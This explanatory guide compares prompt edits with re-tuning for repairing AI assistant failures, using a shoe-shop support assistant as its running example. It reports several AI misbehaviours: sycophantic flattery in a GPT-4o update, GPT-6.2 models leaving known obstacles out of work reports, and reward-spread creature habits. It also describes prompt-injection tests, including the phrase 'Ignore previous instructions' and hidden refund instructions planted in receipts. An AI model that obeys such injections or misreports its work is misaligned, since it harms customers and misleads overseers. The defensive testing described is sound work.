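Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. Both started from Qwen3 8B, and GRPO had 24,000 runs for each task. The scores are percentages on test cases that neither method had used.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several searches (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
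| Following exact instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Finding evidence for a claim (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Keeping personal data private (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

According to the paper's summary, GEPA used up to 35 times fewer runs. That figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 runs the search took to find its best prompt, although the full search used 3,593. Over whole searches, GEPA used about six times fewer runs, which is still a large reduction.

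The table gives one score per method and task, with no margin of error. A 19-point lead on HotpotQA's 300 test questions is far too big to be luck, but the lead on LiveBench is less than one question. GRPO clearly did better on competition mathematics, where a better description of the task probably helps less than practice at solving problems.

The privacy task is the closest to a robustness repair. In it, a trusted model rewrites a user's request before passing it to a more powerful outside model, and the score combines the quality of the final answer with how little personal information leaks. GEPA closed more than half the gap to a perfect score.

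The comparison covers only Qwen3 8B, the one small model that Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned. They also ran GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini, where the average rose from 53.0 to 65.2, but had no trained version to compare it with. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the ranking of training methods changed with model size, so the result for Qwen3 8B may not hold for a larger model. Most of the GRPO runs also adjusted only a small set of added weights, though the gap was similar in a check that trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer. GRPO is not preference optimisation, so these results don't show that a prompt found by search would beat DPO on well-built pairs.

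Prompts developed for one model can help another. Prompts found using Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts found using GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A team that switches models can't assume its prompt will keep working, but it may not have to start over.

### When a search has anything to learn

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, ran GEPA on a different small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and could not reproduce the earlier gain in competition mathematics. The score on AIME 2025 went from 47.0% to 46.9%, while the score on IFBench rose from 35.0% to 39.1%, much as in the earlier study. They averaged 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME questions. Agrawal and colleagues used five, so their gain of 4.7 points for Qwen3 8B amounts to seven answers out of 150.

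Their explanation is that a search can learn only if some prompts are really better than others, and if the difference is large enough to see. For a single test question, with N prompts and M responses to each, the expected variance of the measured scores is

(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

Here pₙ is the true success rate with prompt n, and p̄ is the average of these rates. The first term is noise from randomness in the responses, and it shrinks as M grows. The second term is the real difference between the prompts.

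Suppose the shop compares two prompts on one complaint, with 20 replies for each. If the true success rates are 90% and 70%, the noise term is about 0.004 and the term for the real difference is 0.01, so the better prompt will usually stand out. If the rates are 81% and 80%, the noise term hardly changes, but the term for the real difference falls to 0.000025. The team would need about 3,100 replies per prompt just to make the two terms equal.

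On IFBench, some prompts worked much better than others, and a prompt that helped with one request tended to help with others. On AIME, the prompts differed little in performance. Adding questions made the differences even smaller, because a prompt that helps with one problem can hurt on another, and the effects cancel in the average.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried training on fewer questions. Their method, p1, picks the few whose results depend most on the prompt. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a separate model that writes prompts, while the model answering the questions stays frozen. Training on two questions from AIME 2024 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 to 54.0%. That was the best result from several subsets, and training on another pair gave 50.1%. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the best pair added only 1.4 points. On IFBench, using fewer cases made the result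 worse.

For repair work, a prompt search probably does best on one failure class at a time. The miscounted dates all had the same cause, so one added line helped with every case. A set of unrelated failures is more like AIME, and there may be no single prompt that improves all of them.

The prompts also differed in content. The p1 prompt gave general advice on reasoning, such as writing down dead ends and doubts. GEPA's contained a long note on one type of geometry problem, apparently taken from the training questions, because GEPA instructs the rewriting model to include all the specialised facts in the feedback. Such notes are useful if the same facts will come up again, but otherwise they just make the prompt longer.

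#### Against an expert's prompt

Most studies of prompt optimisation start from a deliberately plain prompt, which makes the gains look large. Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk (2026), in *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question*, compared GEPA's prompts with ones handwritten by experts at a translation company. They used five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on three tasks: putting a client's required terms into a translation, translating, and finding errors in translations.

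Most of the differences in translation quality were too small to be statistically significant. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the expert's prompt translated clearly better, scoring 60.8 against 58.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. In the third task, when one prompt did the whole job, the expert's version was best with all five models at detecting whether a translation contained an error, and its lead was significant with three. GEPA's prompts were better at naming the kind of error with four of the five models.

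So the search roughly matched an expert and rarely did much better, even though GEPA used 60% of a professionally labelled dataset to write and select its prompts. An expert can in principle write a prompt with no labelled cases. But the researchers used GEPA's lightest setting, and a longer search might have done better. A shop with someone who knows the refund policy well could start from that person's prompt and use the search to refine it, a combination that Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues suggest but did not test.

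### Prompt-only defences under attack

None of the GEPA tasks involves an attacker. For prompt injection, the simplest defence is to add a warning to the prompt, or an example of an injection with the right response. Chen and colleagues compared five prompt-only defences with SecAlign, which trains on preference pairs. They call the prompt-only defence that uses examples the strongest of its kind so far. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the best search-based attack succeeded more than 40% of the time against that defence, compared with 8% against SecAlign.

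Search-based attacks of this kind need the model's weights, which outsiders can't read when the model is behind an API, so the prompt-only defences may do better in ordinary use. But the result fits the general weakness of instructions. A warning in the prompt is just more input text, and an attacker who can add unlimited text can try to override it.

The models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones resist injections far better. Much of that improvement came from training. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had reportedly trained to prioritize a user's instructions over tool output. It followed only 1% of injections that began with a sentence such as "Ignore previous instructions". GPT-6 Astra's resistance likewise followed training against automated attacks. These results are little help in estimating how much a warning would add to a current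 model. It may add something, since a model trained to follow its system prompt should also respond more to a warning there. A team can find out by running the same attacks with and without the warning.

### Small changes in the input

Even without an attacker, a prompt that works on tidy test cases may fail on untidy ones. Shi, Wang and colleagues built the PertBench benchmark to measure this (*Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, 2024). They changed the input in nine ways, including typing errors, synonyms, stray characters and paraphrases, and kept the versions that did the most harm while staying close to the original. The tasks were classifying, summarising and simplifying text.

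Most of the changes lowered scores, though extra characters did little or no harm. Shi and colleagues conclude that automatically written prompts are fragile, and they propose a search method, PGO, which has a model describe how the damaged inputs differ from the clean ones and then uses that description to rewrite the prompt. The table gives average scores on damaged inputs with GPT-3.5-turbo. Higher is better in every column, and the last two columns use standard measures of overlap with human-written texts.

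| Prompt | Sorting (% correct) | Summarising (ROUGE-1) | Simplifying (SARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 72.9 | 15.0 | 36.6 |
| EvoPrompt, an earlier search method | 50.0 | 17.4 | 45.6 |
| Search using damaged inputs as examples | 72.2 | 11.8 | 44.6 |
| PGO | 74.3 | 21.6 | 46.8 |

The evidence is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. EvoPrompt's prompts did much worse than handwritten ones at classification, but better at the other two tasks. Part of the low classification score comes from a dataset with six categories, on which EvoPrompt got 1.5% right. Random guessing would do better, so the prompt was probably faulty even on undamaged inputs. Scores on clean inputs would settle this, but the tables don't include them.

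The row for damaged examples is more useful to a repair team. Simply adding messy inputs to the search did not make the prompt robust, and for summaries the resulting prompt did worse than the handwritten one. Shi and colleagues suspect that the model had no clear pattern to work from because there were so many kinds of damage at once. That would agree with the later finding in *p1* about mixed sets of cases.

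A prompt can also fail when the requests change. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, argues that popular search methods often degrade on new kinds of input because they maximise the average score on one set of cases. Li proposes maximising the worst expected score over a range of similar sets instead. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) cites earlier work that also claims prompts tuned on one group of data often fail on another.

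A prompt found by search needs held-out tests as much as a re-tuned model does. In GEPA's own results, two variants of the method, one that merges prompts and one that always edits the current best, selected prompts for Qwen3 8B because they scored well on the selection set. On the IFBench test cases, which use kinds of instruction that do not appear in the training data, those prompts scored 28.2% and 30.4%, while the plain starting prompt scored 36.9%.

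Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, looking for harmless additions that would make a model fail. They started from a short prompt that told GPT-5 Mini where to put its final answer, and the search added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. The model could still do the mathematics, but in most responses it copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. Different people will add odd remarks to the shop's system prompt over the years, and any of them could break an instruction that used to work.

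### Changing the prompt and the weights in turn

Prompt changes and re-tuning can also work together. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) introduced BetterTogether, which improves the prompt, trains the weights and then improves the prompt again. The prompt step searches for good worked examples to include. The model then answers the training questions with that prompt, and its correct answers become data for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning uses a plain prompt instead of the improved one, so the model learns to produce those answers without the examples.

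The experiments covered three models of seven or eight billion parameters on three tasks, with three runs of each combination. In seven of the nine combinations, the best result came from a method that changed both the prompt and the weights. With Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, for example, accuracy was 17.2% at the start, 22.9% after training the weights alone, 33.8% after improving the prompt alone, and 37.6% after three steps combining the two. No single order of steps was consistently best. Training alone gave weak results because a model that answers few questions correctly produces little data to learn from. With Llama-2 on one task, the plain prompt gave so few correct answers that training could not start.

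Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, repeat the alternation many times within one training run. They call the prompts fast weights, because they are quick to change, and the model's actual weights slow ones. Each cycle has two parts:

1. GEPA searches for prompts that suit the current model, using the problems that come next in training, and returns a set of four or eight.
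2. Reinforcement learning updates the weights for six steps. For each problem, the model writes an equal number of responses under each prompt, and training favours the better responses.

The next search starts from the updated model and the previous prompts. Keeping several prompts produces more varied attempts to compare during training.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B. Tiwari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's scores during training to estimate where they would level off. The estimates for alternation and reinforcement learning alone were 47.4% and 43.0% for predicting a program's output, 49.2% and 46.4% for mathematics, and 25.0% and 17.3% for checking facts across several documents. Alternation also ended higher than GEPA alone. On two of the tasks, it matched reinforcement learning's best score in a third of the training steps, though that count excludes the computing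 time for the prompt searches.

The model also changed less. At the same score, its KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower than with reinforcement learning alone, probably because the prompts contain task-specific instructions that the weights then don't have to learn.

Smaller changes to a model seem to leave it better able to learn something else. Tiwari and colleagues trained models on mathematics, then used ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them fact-checking. The model that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% on the new task within 40 steps and never recovered. The model trained by alternation learned the task almost as well as a fresh model. The gap was much smaller when the first subject was physics, 24.2% against 19.9%, so the collapse after mathematics may be an extreme case.

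This matters for a repair loop, in which each round trains a model that earlier rounds have already changed. But the experiments cover reasoning tasks, not safety failures, and the only combination tested was reinforcement learning with GEPA. Tiwari and colleagues point out that preference optimisation would fit into the same scheme, but leave it to future work. Agrawal, who led the work on GEPA, is also a lead author here, so an independent replication would be welcome.

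They also measured how much of the gain came from the weights and how much from the prompt. In mathematics, almost all of it came from the weights. On fact-checking, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, the original weights with the new prompt scored 10.6%, and the two together scored 21.2%. A team that alternates between training the weights and changing the prompt may therefore end up with a model that depends heavily on one particular prompt. If someone later tidied up that prompt, part of the repair could disappear without any change to the model.

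## Choosing between a prompt change and re-tuning

Most teams should try a prompt change before they re-tune, because it is usually cheaper, faster and easier to undo, and it doesn't affect other products. The computer scientist Andrew Ng recommends this order in *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*. Ng's impression, based on the companies Ng works with, is that perhaps 75% of the teams that fine-tune could get good results with simpler methods such as better prompts, and that the other 25% have no better option than fine-tuning. Each advantage of a prompt change has limits, though, and some failures call for training however good the prompt is.

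### What an extra instruction costs

An instruction takes minutes to write, but the firm pays for the model to read it on every call. Suppose a new paragraph in the system prompt is 150 tokens long, and a large company's assistant handles a million calls a day. That adds 150 million tokens a day. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, lists the prices of OpenAI's newest models, which give these costs:

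| Model | Price per million input tokens | Extra cost per day | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $1,200 | $438,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, cached | $0.40 | $60 | $21,900 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $300 | $109,500 |

The cached price applies when a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, so the model doesn't have to process that text again. A busy assistant's system prompt should be billed at close to this price, provided that anything specific to one customer comes at the end. If re-tuning costs $20,000 in staff time and computing, and the tuned model costs no more to run, the company recovers the money in 17 days at Astra's full price and in about 11 months at the cached price.

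Longer replies can cost more than the instruction itself. Astra's output costs $40 per million tokens, so an instruction that makes each reply 30 tokens longer adds another $1,200 a day. The shoe shop, with perhaps 2,000 calls a day, would pay at most $2.40 a day for the extra paragraph and can ignore the cost.

### GPT-4o: a prompt edit, then a rollback

OpenAI used a prompt edit as an emergency repair in April 2025. On 25 April, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas. Within days, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced a first fix, writing in a post quoted by Willison that the company had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". Willison compared leaked copies of the system prompt from before and after the fix and found that the earlier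 one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference as the conversation went on.

OpenAI then withdrew the whole update and returned to an earlier version of the model, announcing the rollback on 29 April (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the fault to training that focused too much on short-term feedback. The company planned to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's own Model Spec has a section against sycophancy.

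A badly chosen instruction can therefore damage seemingly unrelated behaviour, so a team should test a prompt edit as it would test a new model. OpenAI could edit the prompt quickly, but it presumably found the edit insufficient, because it did not keep the update. Nobody can tell from these events how much of the flattery came from the system message and how much from the training, because OpenAI changed both within a few days.

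The rollback also weakens the claim that only prompt changes are easy to undo, since OpenAI could switch back to the older weights it still had. A firm that rents its model depends on the provider to keep the old version available. Reverting the prompt or the weights also doesn't undo a refund promise the assistant has already made.

### How far each repair reaches

Editing one product's prompt leaves every other product unchanged. The effects of training are harder to confine, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) illustrates. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company traced much of this to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with its own system prompt. During training, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style also favoured answers with creature words. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of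 ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature mentions without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI explains that later training can spread such a habit, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. A goblin metaphor does little harm, but a shop that trains its assistant to be firm about refunds could also make it firm with a customer who only wants to change a delivery address.

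The narrow reach of a prompt change is a disadvantage if the fault is in the model itself, but a repair in the weights may not carry over to the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on those two models, in which the company says it adjusted their refusal boundaries after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. Their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been notably robust. A team should rerun its old failure cases on every new model, whichever repair it chose.

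### Six questions to ask in order

1. Is the test right? Someone should check the expected answers, the judge's verdicts and the rule itself before anyone edits a prompt or builds a pair.

2. Does the model behave well when told to? The team states the rule in plain words, adds an example or two and runs the failing cases again, several times each. If the failures stop and the harmless look-alikes still pass, the prompt is the repair. If the model fails even with the rule right beside the customer's question, it may lack the ability and need a tool or a stronger model. A partial improvement is the usual reason to consider training. Ng gives the example of a support chatbot that calls the right function 95% of the time with a good prompt, when the business needs 99%. The team should decide in advance how many versions of the prompt to try, perhaps four, or it will go on adding sentences for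 weeks.

3. Is someone attacking? If so, a warning in the prompt may help, but the lasting repair is usually training, together with limits on what the assistant can do. OpenAI credits new robustness training for GPT-6 Astra's better resistance to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

4. Does the failure appear across products and prompts? The team runs the same cases with no system prompt, then with the prompts of two or three other products. A failure that appears under only one prompt probably comes from that prompt, and deleting a sentence may fix it. One that appears everywhere belongs in the weights, if anyone can change them.

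5. Who controls the prompt, and who can train the model? A team that can't train has to combine a prompt change with outside checks, switch models or report the fault to the provider. The company that trained the model has the opposite difficulty, because it can't edit the system prompts that its customers write.

6. How urgent and how harmful is the failure? The answer decides what the team does today, while the earlier answers decide the lasting repair. If the assistant is giving away customers' addresses, the team should switch off the feature or go back to an earlier version before it tries new wording. The harm also determines how many remaining failures are tolerable. A 1% rate may be fine for untidy formatting and far too high for leaked addresses.

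Some rules are hard to state, which makes the second question difficult to test. Ng's example is whether a chatbot should respond to a frustrated customer by issuing a refund or by calling a manager. If new staff would need many examples before they could decide, training on examples may work better than adding another paragraph of instructions. Ng has seen good results with 100 or fewer examples, but confirming that failures stay within a strict limit would take many more test cases than that.

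### Who can still train a rented model

Preference tuning has become harder to get as a hosted service. OpenAI offered DPO through its API, but the documentation menu in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* now lists all fine-tuning, including DPO, under "Legacy APIs". On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed the service to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July, it also stopped new training by customers who had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The service never included the newest models. The Chinese technology publication 极客公园 (GeekPark) reports in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol do not support fine-tuning.

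Existing tuned models run only until OpenAI shuts down their base models. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists six fine-tuned models among the seventeen. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), and tuned versions of them should stop working then too. A firm that fixed a failure by tuning one of these models will lose the fix along with the model. It can still use the preference pairs to tune a new model, after checking that the new model makes the same mistakes as the rejected responses.

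Microsoft kept fine-tuning for GPT-4o open longer, but only to customers who had started by 31 March 2026. It scheduled the tuned models for retirement on 31 March 2027.

Models with public weights are the main alternative. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers hosted training of open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Customers write the training loop, the program that runs each step of training, so they should be able to add a DPO loss. A team can also keep the weights it has trained, and Ng sees not having to worry about a provider's shutdown as an obvious advantage. But a team that now pays for access to GPT-6.2 would have to switch models first, which is a bigger change than editing the prompt or re-tuning, and the new model will have its own failures.

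Teams should keep their tests independent of the provider too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the company's hosted evaluation platform. A plain file of test cases and a scoring script will work with any model.

### Three failures of one assistant

Suppose the shoe shop finds three more faults in its support assistant, whose model it can both prompt and re-tune. It tries a prompt change for each fault. The figures are invented.

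| Failure | Before | After the prompt trial | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number in the wrong format | 9% of replies | 0.4% | Prompt change |
| Obeying hidden instructions in attached documents | 30% of documents | 12%, then 24% against new attacks | Warning now, then re-tuning, with a separate check on refunds |
| Contradictory answers to reworded questions | 22% of questions | 15% | Re-tuning |

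#### The order number

The shop's software reads the order number from the last line of each reply. At first the test shows 60 failures in 500 replies. Someone reads the 60 and finds that 15 are correct replies that the scoring script rejected because of a full stop. The team corrects the script, which leaves 45 real failures, or 9%.

It then adds one sentence and a sample last line to the system prompt, and the failures fall to two in 500. A prompt change suits this case because nobody is attacking the system and only this product needs the format. Training would be a poor choice even if it were free, because the shop's email assistant runs on the same model and shouldn't end its emails with a line meant for software. For the remaining failures, a short program can check the last line and regenerate the reply if the line is wrong.

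#### The hidden instructions

Customers can attach receipts as documents. The team hides an instruction to approve a refund in each of 300 test documents, and the assistant follows it in 90. With a warning in the system prompt, the assistant follows it in 36.

When the testers rewrite their instructions to get around the warning, the assistant obeys 72 out of 300 (24%), so the warning helps less than the earlier result suggested. Even the 12% rate would be too high against a persistent attacker. If attempts are independent, someone who sends ten documents has a 72% chance (1 − 0.88^10) of succeeding at least once. The email assistant has the same weakness, so the fault isn't specific to one prompt.

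The failure is also harmful, because the assistant can issue refunds. The shop keeps the warning and immediately makes its refund system reject refunds for orders outside the policy, even if the assistant submits them. The shop then trains the assistant on preference pairs with injections in many positions and styles. It keeps the refund check after training, since some attacks will probably still succeed.

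#### The contradictory answers

A customer asks, "Is it OK to machine-wash the canvas pair?" and the assistant says yes. Another asks, "Would machine-washing ruin the canvas pair?" and the assistant also says yes, contradicting its first answer. The team writes 200 questions about shoe care, each in five wordings, and counts a question as failed if the advice differs between wordings. The judge has to compare the advice rather than the words "yes" and "no", because a yes to one wording and a no to another can be consistent. The assistant fails on 44 of the 200 questions.

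The care rules are already in the system prompt. The team rewrites them more clearly and adds an instruction to decide on the advice before answering. Failures fall to 30, with 24 questions newly passing and 10 newly failing. The improvement is probably real (z is about 2.4), but a 15% failure rate is still too high. Another version of the prompt fails on 31 questions, many of them different ones, so the edits are mostly changing which questions fail.

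The assistant gives the right advice for at least two of the five wordings of every failed question, so missing knowledge isn't the problem. The contradictions also appear with the email assistant's prompt and with no system prompt. The shop therefore re-tunes, using the assistant's own correct replies as the chosen responses and its wrong ones as the rejected responses. Advice that shrinks a canvas shoe doesn't endanger anyone, so the shop can spend a few weeks on the data.

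### The prompt as a stopgap

A prompt change can reduce a failure while the team prepares a longer repair. OpenAI did this when its models kept mentioning goblins. For the longer repair, it retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the habit when they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI published a command that lets users start Codex without the instruction, which suggests it did not consider the failure dangerous.

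A more serious case followed in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles, such as a missing file, out of reports on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that instructions added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

So the models could report obstacles more reliably when told to, and OpenAI could improve a finished product without another training run. Some omissions remain, though, and a firm that uses the same models through the API needs to write and test its own instructions. The result compares the models with and without the instructions, so it doesn't show whether re-tuning would have worked better. How OpenAI measured the improvement also matters, because an instruction to mention obstacles could make a model list many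 trivial ones, and a user may miss an important obstacle among them.

### Training on prompted responses

The temporary prompt instruction can also produce the training data for a lasting fix. The team collects good responses while the instruction is in the prompt, then trains the model to give them without it, a method often called context distillation. For the refund complaints, it would work as follows.

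1. Add an instruction that works at least part of the time, such as "A complaint does not change the refund limit. Sympathise, explain the limit and offer a repair."
2. Run a wide range of complaints with this instruction, including complaints from customers who are owed a refund.
3. Check the replies and keep the good ones.
4. Take the instruction out of each stored prompt and leave everything else in, including the 30-day limit.
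5. Train on the good replies by supervised fine-tuning, or use DPO with wrong replies that the assistant gave without the instruction as the rejected responses.
6. Test the new model without the instruction. If it passes, delete the instruction from the live prompt.

Removing the instruction from the training prompts in step 4 makes the model learn to behave correctly without it. Suppose the assistant handles 95% of complaints correctly with the instruction and 60% without it. If the instruction stays in the training prompts, the good replies are already likely, so training has little to correct and may hardly change the 60% rate. Once the instruction is removed, those replies are much less likely, and training has to change the weights to produce them.

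The 30-day limit stays in the prompt, as it did in the preference pairs, because the shop may change it. A useful rule is to train the model on behavior that should last and keep facts that may change in the prompt.

BetterTogether and *Teaching Claude Why* both trained models on responses written with extra help in the prompt, but neither measured how well the combined approach fixes a failure like the shop's.

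If the instruction works on 850 of 1,000 complaints, the 150 that drop out in step 3 are probably the hardest, and a model trained only on the rest may still fail on them. Staff should write replies for some of those 150. They should also remove phrases such as "as my instructions say" from the training replies, since these make no sense once the instruction is gone.

Unwanted habits can enter the training data. When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Before training on the 850 prompted replies, the shop can compare how often each word appears in them and in its staff's own letters. This would help it catch habits such as calling every pair of shoes "trusty".
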